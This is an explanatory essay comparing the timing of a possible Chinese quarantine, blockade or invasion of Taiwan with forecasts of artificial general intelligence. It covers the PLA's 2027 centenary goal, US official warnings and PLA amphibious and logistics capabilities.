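# Could a war over Taiwan come before artificial general intelligence? How the two timelines compare

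## The two events and the possible orders

Different groups of analysts expect, or at least fear, a Chinese attack on Taiwan and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in roughly the same years. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Some military analysts think China could have the means to attack from about 2027, and some AI forecasters expect AGI around the end of the decade. The two subjects have largely separate literatures, but Taiwan links them because it makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. Which event is likelier to come first depends a good deal on what counts as "war" and "AGI", and people who give dates for either often mean different things.

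### Taiwan, Beijing and Washington

The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, while the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan, where it still governs under that name. The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan but claims it as Chinese territory. Its officials describe unification as "a natural requirement" of national rejuvenation, according to the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). National rejuvenation is the Communist Party's programme for restoring China's power and standing by 2049. Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification, but it has never given up the option of force.

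Taiwan governs itself. Its voters elect a legislature and a president, currently Lai Ching-te, and it has about 170,000 active-duty troops. Ha (2026) reported in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, an Institute for the Study of War bulletin, that Lai's Democratic Progressive Party made large gains in the latest local elections but failed to unseat incumbents from the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, in key cities.

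The United States has recognised the government in Beijing since 1979, and it acknowledges, without endorsing, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Taiwan Relations Act, also passed in 1979, commits Washington to supplying Taiwan with defensive arms and keeping up its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but it does not oblige American forces to fight. Successive administrations have mostly chosen not to say whether they would defend Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. A forecast that China will attack Taiwan is therefore not necessarily a forecast of war between China and the United States.

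### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, Chinese law-enforcement vessels take control of shipping to Taiwan without a declared act of war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has described how a limited quarantine might unfold. Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" and gives shipping companies 48 hours' notice. Cargo ships and tankers bound for Taiwan must then file customs declarations with Chinese authorities, and the China Coast Guard may board those that refuse. China's aim is to show that it sets the terms on which goods reach Taiwan, not to starve the island. If most companies comply, China begins to reduce its forces after about a week.

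The choice of word also has a legal side. RAND's *Implications of a Coercive Quarantine of Taiwan* (2022) argues that "blockade" is the wrong term for what China might do, because Beijing does not regard Taiwan's government as sovereign and so, in its view, no state of war between the two could exist.

A blockade usually means a military closure of Taiwan's sea and air routes. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, by Lin, Hart and colleagues, takes its definition from a 2006 textbook of China's National Defense University, which describes an offensive campaign to "sever enemy economic and military connections with the outside world". Taiwan imports about 97 per cent of its energy and reportedly holds less than two months' worth of coal and natural gas for its power stations, so even a partial closure would hurt. In the version closest to Chinese doctrine, the People's Liberation Army (PLA),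 the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, opens with missile strikes and then maintains the closure for months. Lin and colleagues also describe a blockade that relies on sea mines without strikes on Taiwan, and one that uses neither, which they consider the least likely of their scenarios.

An invasion is a landing of Chinese forces intended to take Taiwan's main island. The PLA would have to break through the shore defences, hold a beachhead and build up enough strength to seize key locations. The Department of War rates an invasion as among the most difficult operations the PLA could attempt, and the most decisive. American planners use it as the benchmark for deciding what forces to buy and where to station them. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2025), in *Conquering Taiwan by Other Means*, object that the policy debate has given too little thought to how China might annex the island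 by means short of invasion.

Some plausible attacks fit none of these definitions. The Department of War lists a campaign of missile and air strikes as a separate option, and China could also seize a small outlying island that Taiwan governs, such as Kinmen, just off the Chinese coast.

The chance of one operation is a poor guide to the chance of another. CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* judges a quarantine more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion. Experts from the United States and Taiwan whom CSIS surveyed in 2023 thought a blockade with heavy use of force slightly more likely than an invasion over the following five years. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, the invasion questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, probably leave out blockades, and other prediction markets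 put the chance of a more limited conflict higher.

Adding the probabilities together would count some wars twice, because a blockade may be the opening phase of an invasion, or may fail and turn into one. The likely American response also depends on the scenario. Only 13 per cent of the US experts in a CSIS survey were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine, while the experts had less doubt about a blockade or an invasion.

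People don't use these labels consistently. At the launch of CSIS's *Lights Out?*, a study that ran 26 iterations of a wargame, a speaker described a "blockade" that begins with coast guard and militia vessels boarding and seizing merchant ships. Under the definitions above, that opening move looks more like a quarantine. Comparing forecasts therefore requires checking what event each forecaster had in mind.

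### Which AI milestone?

The same problem is worse for "AGI". In October 2023 Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their median answer was 2116. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, but the answers are 69 years apart. Part of that gap surely reflects how little many respondents had thought about the question, but anyone who quotes "the survey's AGI date" still has to choose between the two.

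The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, handles this by giving each milestone its own test. The definitions below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates. The dates are the medians that Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached.

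| Milestone | Test | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | 2032 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the project's meaning of AGI | 2035 |
| Superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2036 |

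So the date moves by four years with no change of mind about anything except which row to read.

The gap between two rows can overstate how long the step between them would take. Lifland's medians for Automated Coder and AGI are three years apart, yet he thinks the step from one to the other would probably take only about 1.25 years. Both figures can be right because each stage has a small chance of taking a decade or more, which makes the median time for the two stages combined longer than the sum of their typical durations.

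These forecasts are also somewhat out of date, because Lifland was quoting figures from around the start of 2026 in the interview, which AXRP released that August. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median for Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their AGI timelines also shortened by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's AGI median was December 2030 in January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), so the revision puts it at roughly mid-2029. The same shift puts Lifland's at roughly mid-2033. A summer update shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

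An invasion in 2031 would come after both of Kokotajlo's medians. It would come after Lifland's median for the Automated Coder but about two years before his median for AGI.

In the summer update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecast dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A war that interrupted the supply of chips would break that assumption, so the dates apply only if no such interruption happens.

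### Compute and TSMC

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and it comes mostly from very large numbers of specialised chips working together. The AI Futures Project ranks it above labour and data as an input to AI progress, because developers need it both to train each new model and to run the experiments that lead to the next one. The companies that design the leading AI chips mostly do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, where its plants are within reach of Chinese missiles and depend on imported energy. A conflict over the island would therefore threaten the supply of compute even if nobody involved cared about AI. It would harm both the United States and China, since China also relies on Taiwan for much of its compute.

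### Recognition of AGI

The comparison also needs a third event, recognition, which is when a government's leaders believe AGI is near and let that belief shape major decisions. Recognition could come years before AGI or only after it, and it could come much earlier in Washington than in Beijing, or the reverse. Leaders could also be wrong and act on this belief when AGI is still decades away.

The point at which a government wakes up to AI is harder to date than a war or a technical milestone. Politicians can make speeches about AI without changing anything important, so their decisions are better evidence. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China "wakes up" in mid-2026, when the Party consolidates the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions in the summer of 2026, it concluded that this had not yet happened, though it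 expected that China, like other countries, had woken up to some degree. Its forecasters added that they are not China experts, and a secret change of policy would be hard to see from outside.

Whether leaders recognize that AGI is close matters because it changes what a war over Taiwan would be about. Beijing has wanted the island since long before anyone worried about AI, and it could decide to fight over a perceived provocation, or because Xi Jinping wants unification in his lifetime. Leaders who thought AGI was close would still have those reasons, but they would also have Taiwan's chips to fight over. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mainly criticizes AI forecasters for tending to consider only a war motivated by AI. In *AI 2027*, for instance, China contemplates an invasion or blockade only as a response to America's lead in compute. The essay claims no expertise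 on China and does not predict a war, but it argues that there is a decent chance one starts before leaders on either side take AGI seriously. That limited claim seems right, and it matters more the later one expects AGI to arrive.

### The possible orders

Putting the three events together gives four main orders.

- If war comes before recognition, it could delay AGI by cutting off chips, and a government that did not yet prize compute might bargain away access to it in a settlement.
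- If war comes after recognition but before AGI, chip plants and data centres could become military targets, with little room left for safety research or for any agreement on AI.
- If AGI comes before any war, AI could alter who would win a fight over Taiwan, or whether anyone starts one, and the loss of TSMC's plants would come too late to delay AGI.
- If neither comes for decades, governments would have time to spread chip production and negotiate over AI, and policies that accepted large risks for the sake of speed would look like mistakes.

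Some histories would fit more than one of these orders. Leaders might recognise AGI in the middle of a war that began for other reasons, and the essay's author fears that this could quickly become dangerous, with both sides starting secret crash programmes and attacking each other's data centres. The first two orders would also be hard to tell apart if only one government recognised AGI, because one side would be fighting over AI and the other over Taiwan.

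The definitions can change the answer even when the facts are agreed. Suppose that China imposes a two-week quarantine on Taiwan in 2028, a leading company reaches the Automated Coder milestone in 2029, the PLA blockades Taiwan in 2031, and AGI, meaning top-expert-dominating AI, arrives in 2033 with no invasion. A forecaster who counts quarantines would say that the conflict came first. So would one who compares a blockade with AGI, but one who compares a blockade with the Automated Coder would say that AI came first. If only an invasion counts, the conflict would not have happened yet. The 2033 date would also need careful interpretation, because AGI might have arrived sooner without the blockade.

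## What 2027 means for the Chinese military

The year 2027 entered the debate about Taiwan through one line in a Chinese Communist Party communiqué. The Party's Central Committee, the few hundred senior officials who formally lead it between congresses, issued the communiqué at its Fifth Plenum in October 2020. It gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA) until 2027 to reach its "centenary goal of army building", in the translation that Saxena (2026) gives in *China’s Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question*, a brief from an Indian think tank. The PLA marks its centenary on 1 August 2027 because it dates its founding to the Nanchang Uprising a hundred years earlier.

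The defence ministry's spokesman, Ren Guoqiang, explained the phrase at a press conference that November. The PLA would speed up its "mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation", modernise its theory, organisation, personnel and equipment, train harder for combat, and become better able to defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests. Saxena observes that nothing on this list suggests a sequence for an invasion. That is true, but the list might look much the same if China had such a sequence, because Beijing treats Taiwan as a question of sovereignty and no government would announce an attack years ahead.

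The PLA already had targets for 2020, 2035 and the middle of the century. It is meant to have "basically" completed its modernisation by 2035 and to be a "world-class" force by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In March 2021 Xi said that these targets still stood and that 2027 was a necessary additional step, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal*, a review of Chinese and Western writing. The 2020 deadline has passed, so most accounts now list the targets as 2027, 2035 and 2049.

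The Party may well have set the new date partly to replace a target that was about to expire. Shen Ming-shih, a Taiwanese defence scholar, gave this explanation in an October 2020 brief for Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, as the 2020 deadline for completing mechanisation approached. According to the Department of War's December 2025 report, the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, had already adopted the 2027 goal internally in late 2019. That was about three years before ChatGPT came out, so it is very unlikely that anyone chose 2027 with AGI in mind, and the date's overlap with the shorter AI forecasts looks like a coincidence.

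### Intelligentisation and its need for chips

The centenary goal includes AI under the name "intelligentisation". Mechanisation gives a military modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatisation connects them through sensors and data networks. Intelligentisation adds AI that helps commanders interpret the data and act on it faster than the enemy.

The PLA's main concept for fighting the United States, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, shows what this would involve. A single network would link sensors and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. AI would process the information quickly enough for commanders to find weak points in the American system of operations, and they would then concentrate forces from every domain against those points. This use of AI is narrower than the milestones that forecasters try to date, so the PLA could meet the intelligentisation part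 of its goal without anything close to AGI.

Shen doubted that the PLA would manage even that on time. The 2020 brief argued that intelligentisation depends on access to semiconductors, and that the PLA "may well fall short of the target". Saxena stresses that this is a hedge, not a prediction. Evidence since then is mixed. Beijing was still denouncing American export controls on advanced technology in 2024, which suggests that the controls hurt. But Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in March 2026 that China was the United States' most capable competitor in AI and aimed to displace it as world leader by 2030, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Neither point shows how much AI ordinary PLA units can use. China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan, so an attack could cut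 off chips that the PLA needs for intelligentisation.

### How Washington read the date

The American focus on 2027 began five months after the plenum. On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, the retiring head of US Indo-Pacific Command, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Dan Sullivan listed several alarming things China had done under Xi and asked whether they changed the odds of a conflict around Taiwan. Davidson replied that Taiwan was clearly one of Beijing's ambitions and that the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". The years from 2021 to 2027 soon became known as the Davidson window.

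Davidson mentioned neither 2027 nor an invasion, and "threat" can refer to China's capabilities, its intentions, or both, so readers have interpreted his testimony differently. Erickson (2021), in *The Pentagon’s 2021 China Military Power Report*, took Davidson to be warning about both capabilities and "likely intentions". The American Legion's *U.S. Army Pacific plans for possibility of war over Taiwan next year* (2026), a reprinted Stars and Stripes article, presents the testimony as a claim about military capacity alone.

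General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told Congress that the warning came from a speech in which Xi called on the PLA to "develop capabilities to seize Taiwan and move it from 2035 to 2027". Defense News, which recounts the episode in a 2024 history of the date, notes that US officials have not shared the text of the speech. The best-known evidence for an accelerated Taiwan timetable is therefore a document that nobody outside government can read. Milley's account also seems to conflict with the Pentagon's 2021 report on China, which Erickson quotes as finding that the 2027 goals "did not clearly shift forward" the PLA's declared objectives for 2035 and 2049. Both could be right, because the report dealt with declared objectives and Milley described a private instruction.

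The best-known version of the claim comes from William Burns, then the CIA's director, who said in February 2023 that Xi had instructed the PLA to be able to successfully invade Taiwan by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year.

The caveat is easily lost. Defense News describes a hearing where then-Representative Elaine Luria argued with Milley over whether earlier witnesses had said that China would invade by 2027. Milley said they had not, then added that "intent is something that can change quickly". The exchange could leave a listener unsure what China intends.

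The December 2025 Pentagon report contains the strongest official statement so far. According to its summary, China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The body of the report is more tentative. It explains that the PLA has tied its 2027 goals to developing three "strategic capabilities", and then interprets them:

- "Strategic decisive victory" likely requires the PLA to be able to prevail at acceptable cost, probably in a war over Taiwan in which the United States takes part.
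- "Strategic counterbalance" likely requires enough nuclear and other deterrent power to keep American involvement limited.
- "Strategic deterrence and control" likely requires the means to stop other countries from joining in or exploiting the war.

The words "likely" and "probably" in that passage are the department's own. The department also concedes that China has not revealed significant requirements of the goals. The confident sentence in the summary is therefore an inference from Chinese military phrases, perhaps supported by intelligence that the department cannot publish. It also describes what China expects. The PLA may not meet those expectations, especially after purges that have left the Central Military Commission with two members.

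Three months later the emphasis had changed. In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have set no date for unification (ODNI, 2026). It judged that Beijing would probably spend 2026 trying to set the conditions for eventual unification without conflict. It also said Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely challenging and could well fail, especially if the United States intervened.

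The Washington Times (2026) reported that China experts considered the judgment on 2027 faulty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns. The assessment is consistent with what Burns said, however, because an order to be ready by 2027 does not imply a plan to invade that year. The same assessment finds that the PLA is making steady but uneven progress on the capabilities it would need.

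The ODNI judgment is also narrower than some headlines suggested. It covers only an invasion in 2027, so it doesn't rule out a quarantine or a blockade and provides little information about 2028. The word "currently" is important because the judgment describes the intentions of a small number of leaders, which could change.

### An anniversary, an order and an invasion date

Much of the confusion about 2027 comes from merging three claims, and the evidence for them differs a lot. The first is that the Party has set a modernisation target for that year, which is an anniversary. The second is that Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready to take Taiwan by then. The third is that China plans to attack that year.

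The 2027 target may be serious even though it coincides with the PLA's centenary. A Party journal described the centenary goal in 2023 as the most crucial of the three modernisation steps, and the PLA has attached demanding capabilities to it. Some Western analysts suggested in 2021 that the date was only symbolic, and round-number targets are a normal way to make a bureaucracy hurry. Chad Sbragia, who used to run the Pentagon's China policy, called 2027 "a yardstick", and Defense News compares it to the American Replicator programme, under which the Pentagon promised thousands of drones by August 2025.

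The public knows of the readiness order only through American officials describing secret intelligence, and China has never publicly confirmed such an order. The officials' statements may not be independent, since Milley traced Davidson's warning to a single speech by Xi, and Burns could have been drawing on the same material. Their wording also varies. An army can "develop capabilities to seize Taiwan" without being ready to conduct a successful invasion, and getting from one to the other could easily take several years.

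Chinese publications offer some indirect support for an order to prepare. According to the Pentagon, Chinese media have connected the 2027 goals to countering the US military in the region and pushing Taiwan's leaders to negotiate on Beijing's terms, though this describes coercion rather than a landing. The Jamestown Foundation found that Chinese sources rarely tie the goal explicitly to unification. The main exception it found is a 2023 article by Lieutenant General He Lei of the Academy of Military Sciences, who argued that the PLA must meet the 2027 goal on schedule to be capable of its missions, including national unification. He Lei did not call 2027 a deadline for using force.

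Some kind of readiness order seems more likely than not. A CIA director said publicly and in specific terms that one exists, and such an order would fit the direction of the PLA's build-up. Its exact content remains unknown.

There is no comparable public evidence that China has set an invasion date. According to an American official, Xi sounded exasperated at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 by US reports about military action in 2027 or 2035, and said, "There are no such plans." His denial is weak evidence, because he would presumably have said the same either way. The ODNI assessment is stronger evidence, as is Chinese law, which sets conditions for using force, in particular an attempt by Taiwan to declare independence, but gives no date. Toshi Yoshihara, who studies the PLA, told Defense News that politicians like to keep their options open and that a deadline is the last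 thing Xi would want. Chinese academics and officers who write about a timetable for Taiwan often have in mind years well after 2027.

### What the date did to American policy

The 2027 date changed how Washington spends money, whatever the Party meant by it. Defense News quotes a Republican congressional aide who saw a "direct line" from Davidson's comments to the American financing of Taiwan's arms purchases. Congress authorized the Pentagon to send Taiwan $1 billion of weapons a year. A 2024 spending law included nearly $2 billion to replace what the Pentagon sends and another $2 billion in financing for Taiwan to buy American equipment. Indo-Pacific Command listed $26.5 billion in priorities for its own forces for the 2025 budget year, and the Pentagon's request included about $15 billion of that.

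Axios' *Taiwan 2027* cites Randy Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense, who said that the United States made its huge investments in domestic chip manufacturing with the 2027 timeline in mind. If he is right, the Chinese military's 2027 anniversary has already had some effect, even without a war, on where AI chips will come from.

US Army Pacific still plans around 2027. Its commander, General Ronald Clark, told a conference in Honolulu on 27 October 2026 that the Davidson window was "still valid". The command's preparations assume that by 2027 China will be able to take Taiwan and may also want to, and Clark said the Army needed to be ready by then. Under a programme called Army Ready Forward, the command rotates troops, equipment and supplies through the island chains nearest to China.

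That is a deadline for American preparations, and it would make sense even to a planner who thought war in 2027 unlikely. Clark is also not an independent source on the window. ChinaTechNews.com's *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that Clark was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who is Clark's superior in the region and holds Davidson's old post, takes a different line. On 5 December 2026 he said he had always avoided treating 2027 as a "sell by or a go by date", because his forces have to be ready every day. He did not find this reassuring. In *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026), Paparo distinguishes a war of necessity, for which the PLA has always kept some level of readiness, from a war of choice, for which it is now preparing. He thinks what matters is how confident China's leaders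 are and how fast their confidence is growing.

Planning for a near deadline also has drawbacks. Money the Pentagon spends on weapons that will be available by 2027 cannot go to forces for the 2030s, and China's own goals run to 2049. For that reason, Biden administration officials resisted focusing on a threat this decade. Zack Cooper, of the American Enterprise Institute, warned against "eating our seed corn".

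### Budgets and deterrence

Sceptics suspect that the warnings were partly meant to win funding. Davidson gave his while arguing for a large increase in the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a fund for US forces in the region, and he has since joined the board of AV, a defence contractor. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, was seeking a special budget of about $9 billion when he warned in 2021 of what China could do by 2025. Saxena describes the American reading of 2027 as alarmist.

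The budget incentive is real, but it is weak evidence that the warnings were insincere. Commanders testify to Congress largely to explain what they need, so almost any warning from one, sincere or not, will come with a request for money. Lawmakers had already created the Pacific Deterrence Initiative before Davidson spoke, so the concern did not start with him. Burns, who had no Pacific fleet to pay for, made the more specific claim. And in 2023, when alarm about the date was at its height, Pentagon officials tried to calm it. They began repeating that conflict with China was "neither imminent nor inevitable", which would be an odd choice for a department interested only in a larger budget.

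"I'm hoping to be wrong," Davidson said on a podcast in November 2026. He argued that if no war comes, the measures he and others recommended will have worked. *'Davidson Window' Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong* (Altman, 2026) lists several measures he had in mind, including American missile units in the Philippines, deeper exercises with Japan and Australia, and Japan's decision to double its defence spending to 2 per cent of GDP.

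This could well be right, and the mechanism has some support. ODNI says that Beijing will weigh the prospect of American intervention, and that Chinese officials think it would make an invasion more likely to fail. But the argument also makes Davidson's warning impossible to refute, because if no war comes by 2027, its defenders can say that people listened. Showing that deterrence made the difference would require evidence that Beijing seriously considered attacking in these years and drew back because of what the United States and its allies did, and no such evidence is public.

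The preparations have also been patchy. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, told Axios in December 2025 that work on new Pacific airstrips, ports and bases was largely in its early stages and moving at a peacetime pace. Taiwan was not going to receive all of its new F-16 fighters by the promised date, the end of 2026. If China has held back, these preparations are probably not the main reason. Arming Taiwan can also raise tensions in the short run. After Washington announced a record $11.1 billion arms package that month, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said such moves could turn Taiwan into a "powder keg". Large PLA exercises around the island followed, although according to Axios, Beijing had probably planned them already.

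### The record of dated warnings

Several officials have attached years to the danger, and some of those years have now passed.

| Who and when | What the warning concerned | Year given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, March 2021 | A "manifest" threat to Taiwan | By 2027 | Still open, and hard to score |
| Chiu, 2021 | China's ability to mount a "full-scale" invasion | By 2025 | No invasion; the ability is disputed |
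| Gilday, autumn 2022 | An attack that the US Navy had to be ready for at once | As early as 2022 | No attack |
| Minihan, early 2023 | War between the United States and China | 2025 | Wrong |

Of these, only General Mike Minihan's is a clear forecast of war. Minihan led Air Mobility Command, which runs the US Air Force's transport and tanker aircraft. In a leaked memo, he wrote, "My gut tells me we will fight [China] in 2025." He added that he hoped he was wrong, and the two countries did not go to war that year.

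Admiral Mike Gilday, then the head of the US Navy, made a weaker claim. In the autumn of 2022 he called for a "fight tonight" approach to the region and would not rule out an attack as early as that year. No attack came in 2022, but this does not prove him wrong, because declining to rule out an attack gives little indication of how likely one is.

Chiu's warning is the hardest to judge because it was about ability. China did not invade in 2025, but that is almost no evidence about whether it could have. The Pentagon reported that December that China expected to be able to win by the end of 2027, which suggests that Chiu was early. He may still have been right if a "full-scale" invasion requires only landing troops, rather than winning. Saxena, summarising the view in Taipei, writes that the PLA could already land troops on Taiwan's western beaches but would have difficulty supplying several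 divisions once they were ashore.

The record contains one failed forecast of war. That is a reason to doubt confident predictions about a particular year, especially those based on gut feeling, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. If the chance of war were 5 per cent a year, five years would still pass without one about 77 per cent of the time.

If China has not attacked by the end of 2027, many people will say that the 2027 forecasts were wrong. That criticism would be fair only for those who predicted an invasion. Burns explicitly declined to predict one, and the Pentagon's report gave a date for a capability. A capability forecast gives at most a rough idea of when one obstacle to war might go away. Nothing in the official record treats 2027 as the likely year of a war, so setting "war in 2027" beside a forecast of AGI in 2029 would compare two different kinds of date.

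The capability forecast will be hard to check as well. The Party has kept many of the requirements secret, and a senior US defence official told Defense News that it was difficult to judge whether China was on pace. Beijing has good reason to announce in August 2027 that the PLA has met its goal, whether or not it has. Paparo expects any Chinese declaration of readiness to attack Taiwan to be "more or less a political declaration".

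## Whether China is ready and what would decide the moment

China's forces and exercises are better evidence of readiness than anything Beijing says. China has prepared for some stages of an invasion much better than others. It has plenty of missiles for the opening strikes. Its biggest weakness is probably supplying an army after the landing, which requires a working port or a substitute.

### Crossing the strait and landing

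A landing would probably follow missile and air strikes on Taiwan's command posts, air bases and radars. China would also have to keep American forces out or defeat them. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026), Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, writes that Chinese military doctrine requires the ability to do this before even attempting a landing. He cites Pentagon figures showing that China has 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range ballistic missiles. China has also built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters in about a decade, while the US Air Force has built 22 at its bases in the region.

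The next problem is shipping. Experts told Reuters (2025) that the Chinese navy's own landing ships can carry only about 20,000 troops in a first attack. Estimates of the force China would need to subdue Taiwan run from 300,000 to 1 million or more. Even on the lowest estimate, more than nine-tenths of that force would have to travel later or in other ships.

China can supplement its navy's landing ships with its merchant fleet, which the PLA has legal authority to commandeer. The PLA uses modified roll-on/roll-off ferries, which normally carry cars, to launch amphibious armoured vehicles that swim ashore. It also practises with civilian landing craft, flat cargo ships about 90 metres long that can run up to a beach and lower a ramp. Shugart and Dahm (2026) argue in *Flooding the Zone* that these craft could fill the gap between the first assault and the capture of a port, because they can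 land trucks and heavy armour that cannot swim. The craft could bring ashore several times as much as the navy's traditional landing ships, according to *China's Use of Civilian Landing Craft*, a CSIS podcast interview with the two researchers.

After studying Chinese exercises up to September 2022, Michael Dahm judged that China's merchant fleet was "still probably unable" to support a large invasion, Naval News reported in *China continues to exploit commercial shipping for sealift*. But by March 2025, Dahm and Shugart thought the PLA might have significantly advanced its timetable.

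That August the PLA combined many of these methods in one large exercise. *China Is Rehearsing More Than Amphibious Landings* (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026) traces it using satellite images and ship-tracking data. The exercise began in a bay in Guangdong province, where vehicles came ashore through a port, over a floating causeway and directly from landing craft. The ships then spread to three more bays farther up the coast. The sites stretched over about 360 kilometres, roughly the length of Taiwan's west coast from Taipei to Kaohsiung, so the PLA may have been practising landings at several places at once.

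Lee Hsi-min, a former chief of Taiwan's armed forces, told Reuters that many small landings could be harder to defend against than a few concentrated ones. A senior Taiwanese defence official said China would find it nearly impossible to use such landing craft in a real invasion because soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles could hit them. The exercise doesn't settle the matter, since the sea was fairly calm and nobody was shooting. Wang and colleagues doubt that commanders would risk people and equipment in rough seas just for practice. The PLA could therefore keep improving for years without anyone learning how many of these ships would survive.

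### Ports, piers and supplies

The view in Taipei that supply is the PLA's main constraint is based on the difficulty of getting supplies ashore. Tanks and other tracked vehicles can probably cross the tidal mudflats on Taiwan's west coast, but Saxena notes that the trucks behind them may not cross fast enough to supply several divisions. Ships would have to keep returning with fuel, food and ammunition, and only small ships with small loads can unload at a beach.

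The ports of Taipei, Kaohsiung, Keelung and Taichung are therefore important. Taiwan's defenders have planned to hold or wreck them, so the PLA could capture a port it cannot use. Taiwan would also try to sink the supply ships and hold its cities, and the PLA has very little experience of urban fighting. An invasion could fail well after a successful landing if the troops ashore ran short of ammunition.

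China has built special barges, which analysts call Shuiqiao ("water bridge"), to get round this problem. Three of them link up to form a relocatable pier 820 metres long, according to Dahm and Shugart's *Bridges Over Troubled Waters* (2025). The barges stand on legs lowered to the seabed, and ships can dock at five points. Dahm and Shugart estimate that a heavy battalion with 150 vehicles would need at least 30 minutes, and more realistically 40 to 60, to drive off a ferry and along the single-lane bridge.

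Even at the slow end of that range, ten hours of uninterrupted unloading would bring 1,500 vehicles ashore. Shugart said that delivering that many vehicles without capturing a port "changes the calculus" of an invasion (quoted in The Maritime Executive, *China's "Invasion Barge" Piers Can Receive Five Ro/Ros at a Time*).

But the PLA could hardly count on ten uninterrupted hours. While a ferry unloads, the pier cannot move and shows up clearly on radar, and Taiwan has Harpoon and Hsiung Feng anti-ship missiles to fire at it. The pier would also be exposed for much longer than the 40 to 60 minutes for one battalion, because it has to stay in place for days to supply an army. Erickson (2025) notes in *China's Secret Weapon for Taiwan Invasion* that the barges cannot defend themselves and had so far been seen operating only in very calm water. The PLA would have to secure the beach and suppress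 Taiwan's missiles and artillery before using them. A commentator on Chinese state television likewise described the barges as "a sign of victory" that would appear once China controlled the air and sea.

The vehicles then have to leave the beach. Dahm and Shugart warn that the barges could land more than the PLA can move out through Taiwan's restricted terrain, and that a single defended road could become a trap. In the August 2025 exercise, Reuters counted at least 330 vehicles on and near one beach. In a war, they would have been an inviting target.

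The barges give China more places to land and make capturing a port intact less urgent, but they are of little use while Taiwan can still shoot at them. They do make clear that Beijing wants the option of an invasion, since no other country has such ships and Erickson argues that disaster relief would not require them.

### Quarantine and blockade

The lesser operations avoid most of these difficulties because no army has to live off a beach.

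| Operation | What China would have to do | Main difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Stop and board merchant ships with coast guard vessels | Getting shipping companies to comply | Coast guard already practises inspections around Kinmen and Matsu |
| Blockade | Close sea and air routes, perhaps for months | Keeping them closed if the United States intervenes | Pentagon judges China able to do it |
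| Invasion | Land an army, then supply it through a port or over piers | Protecting ships and piers under fire | Disputed |

*China's Use of Force on Taiwan* (Wuthnow, 2026) reports the Pentagon's judgement that China can already carry out a blockade or a punitive missile strike. Urmas Hõbepappel of the Estonian defence think tank ICDS is less sure, arguing in *Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (2026) that the PLA has not yet adopted a new system of joint training, which it would need for a blockade as well as a landing. Both could be right, because starting a blockade is easier than maintaining one against the US Navy.

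If the Pentagon is correct, China has had the means for a blockade for some time and has chosen not to use them. Joel Wuthnow attributes this to the risk that even a limited use of force could escalate beyond Beijing's control, especially if the United States became involved. China may also doubt that a blockade would work. Shugart thinks coercion short of invasion is unlikely to achieve Beijing's political goals, whereas Saxena thinks China has designed its whole approach to win without landing troops.

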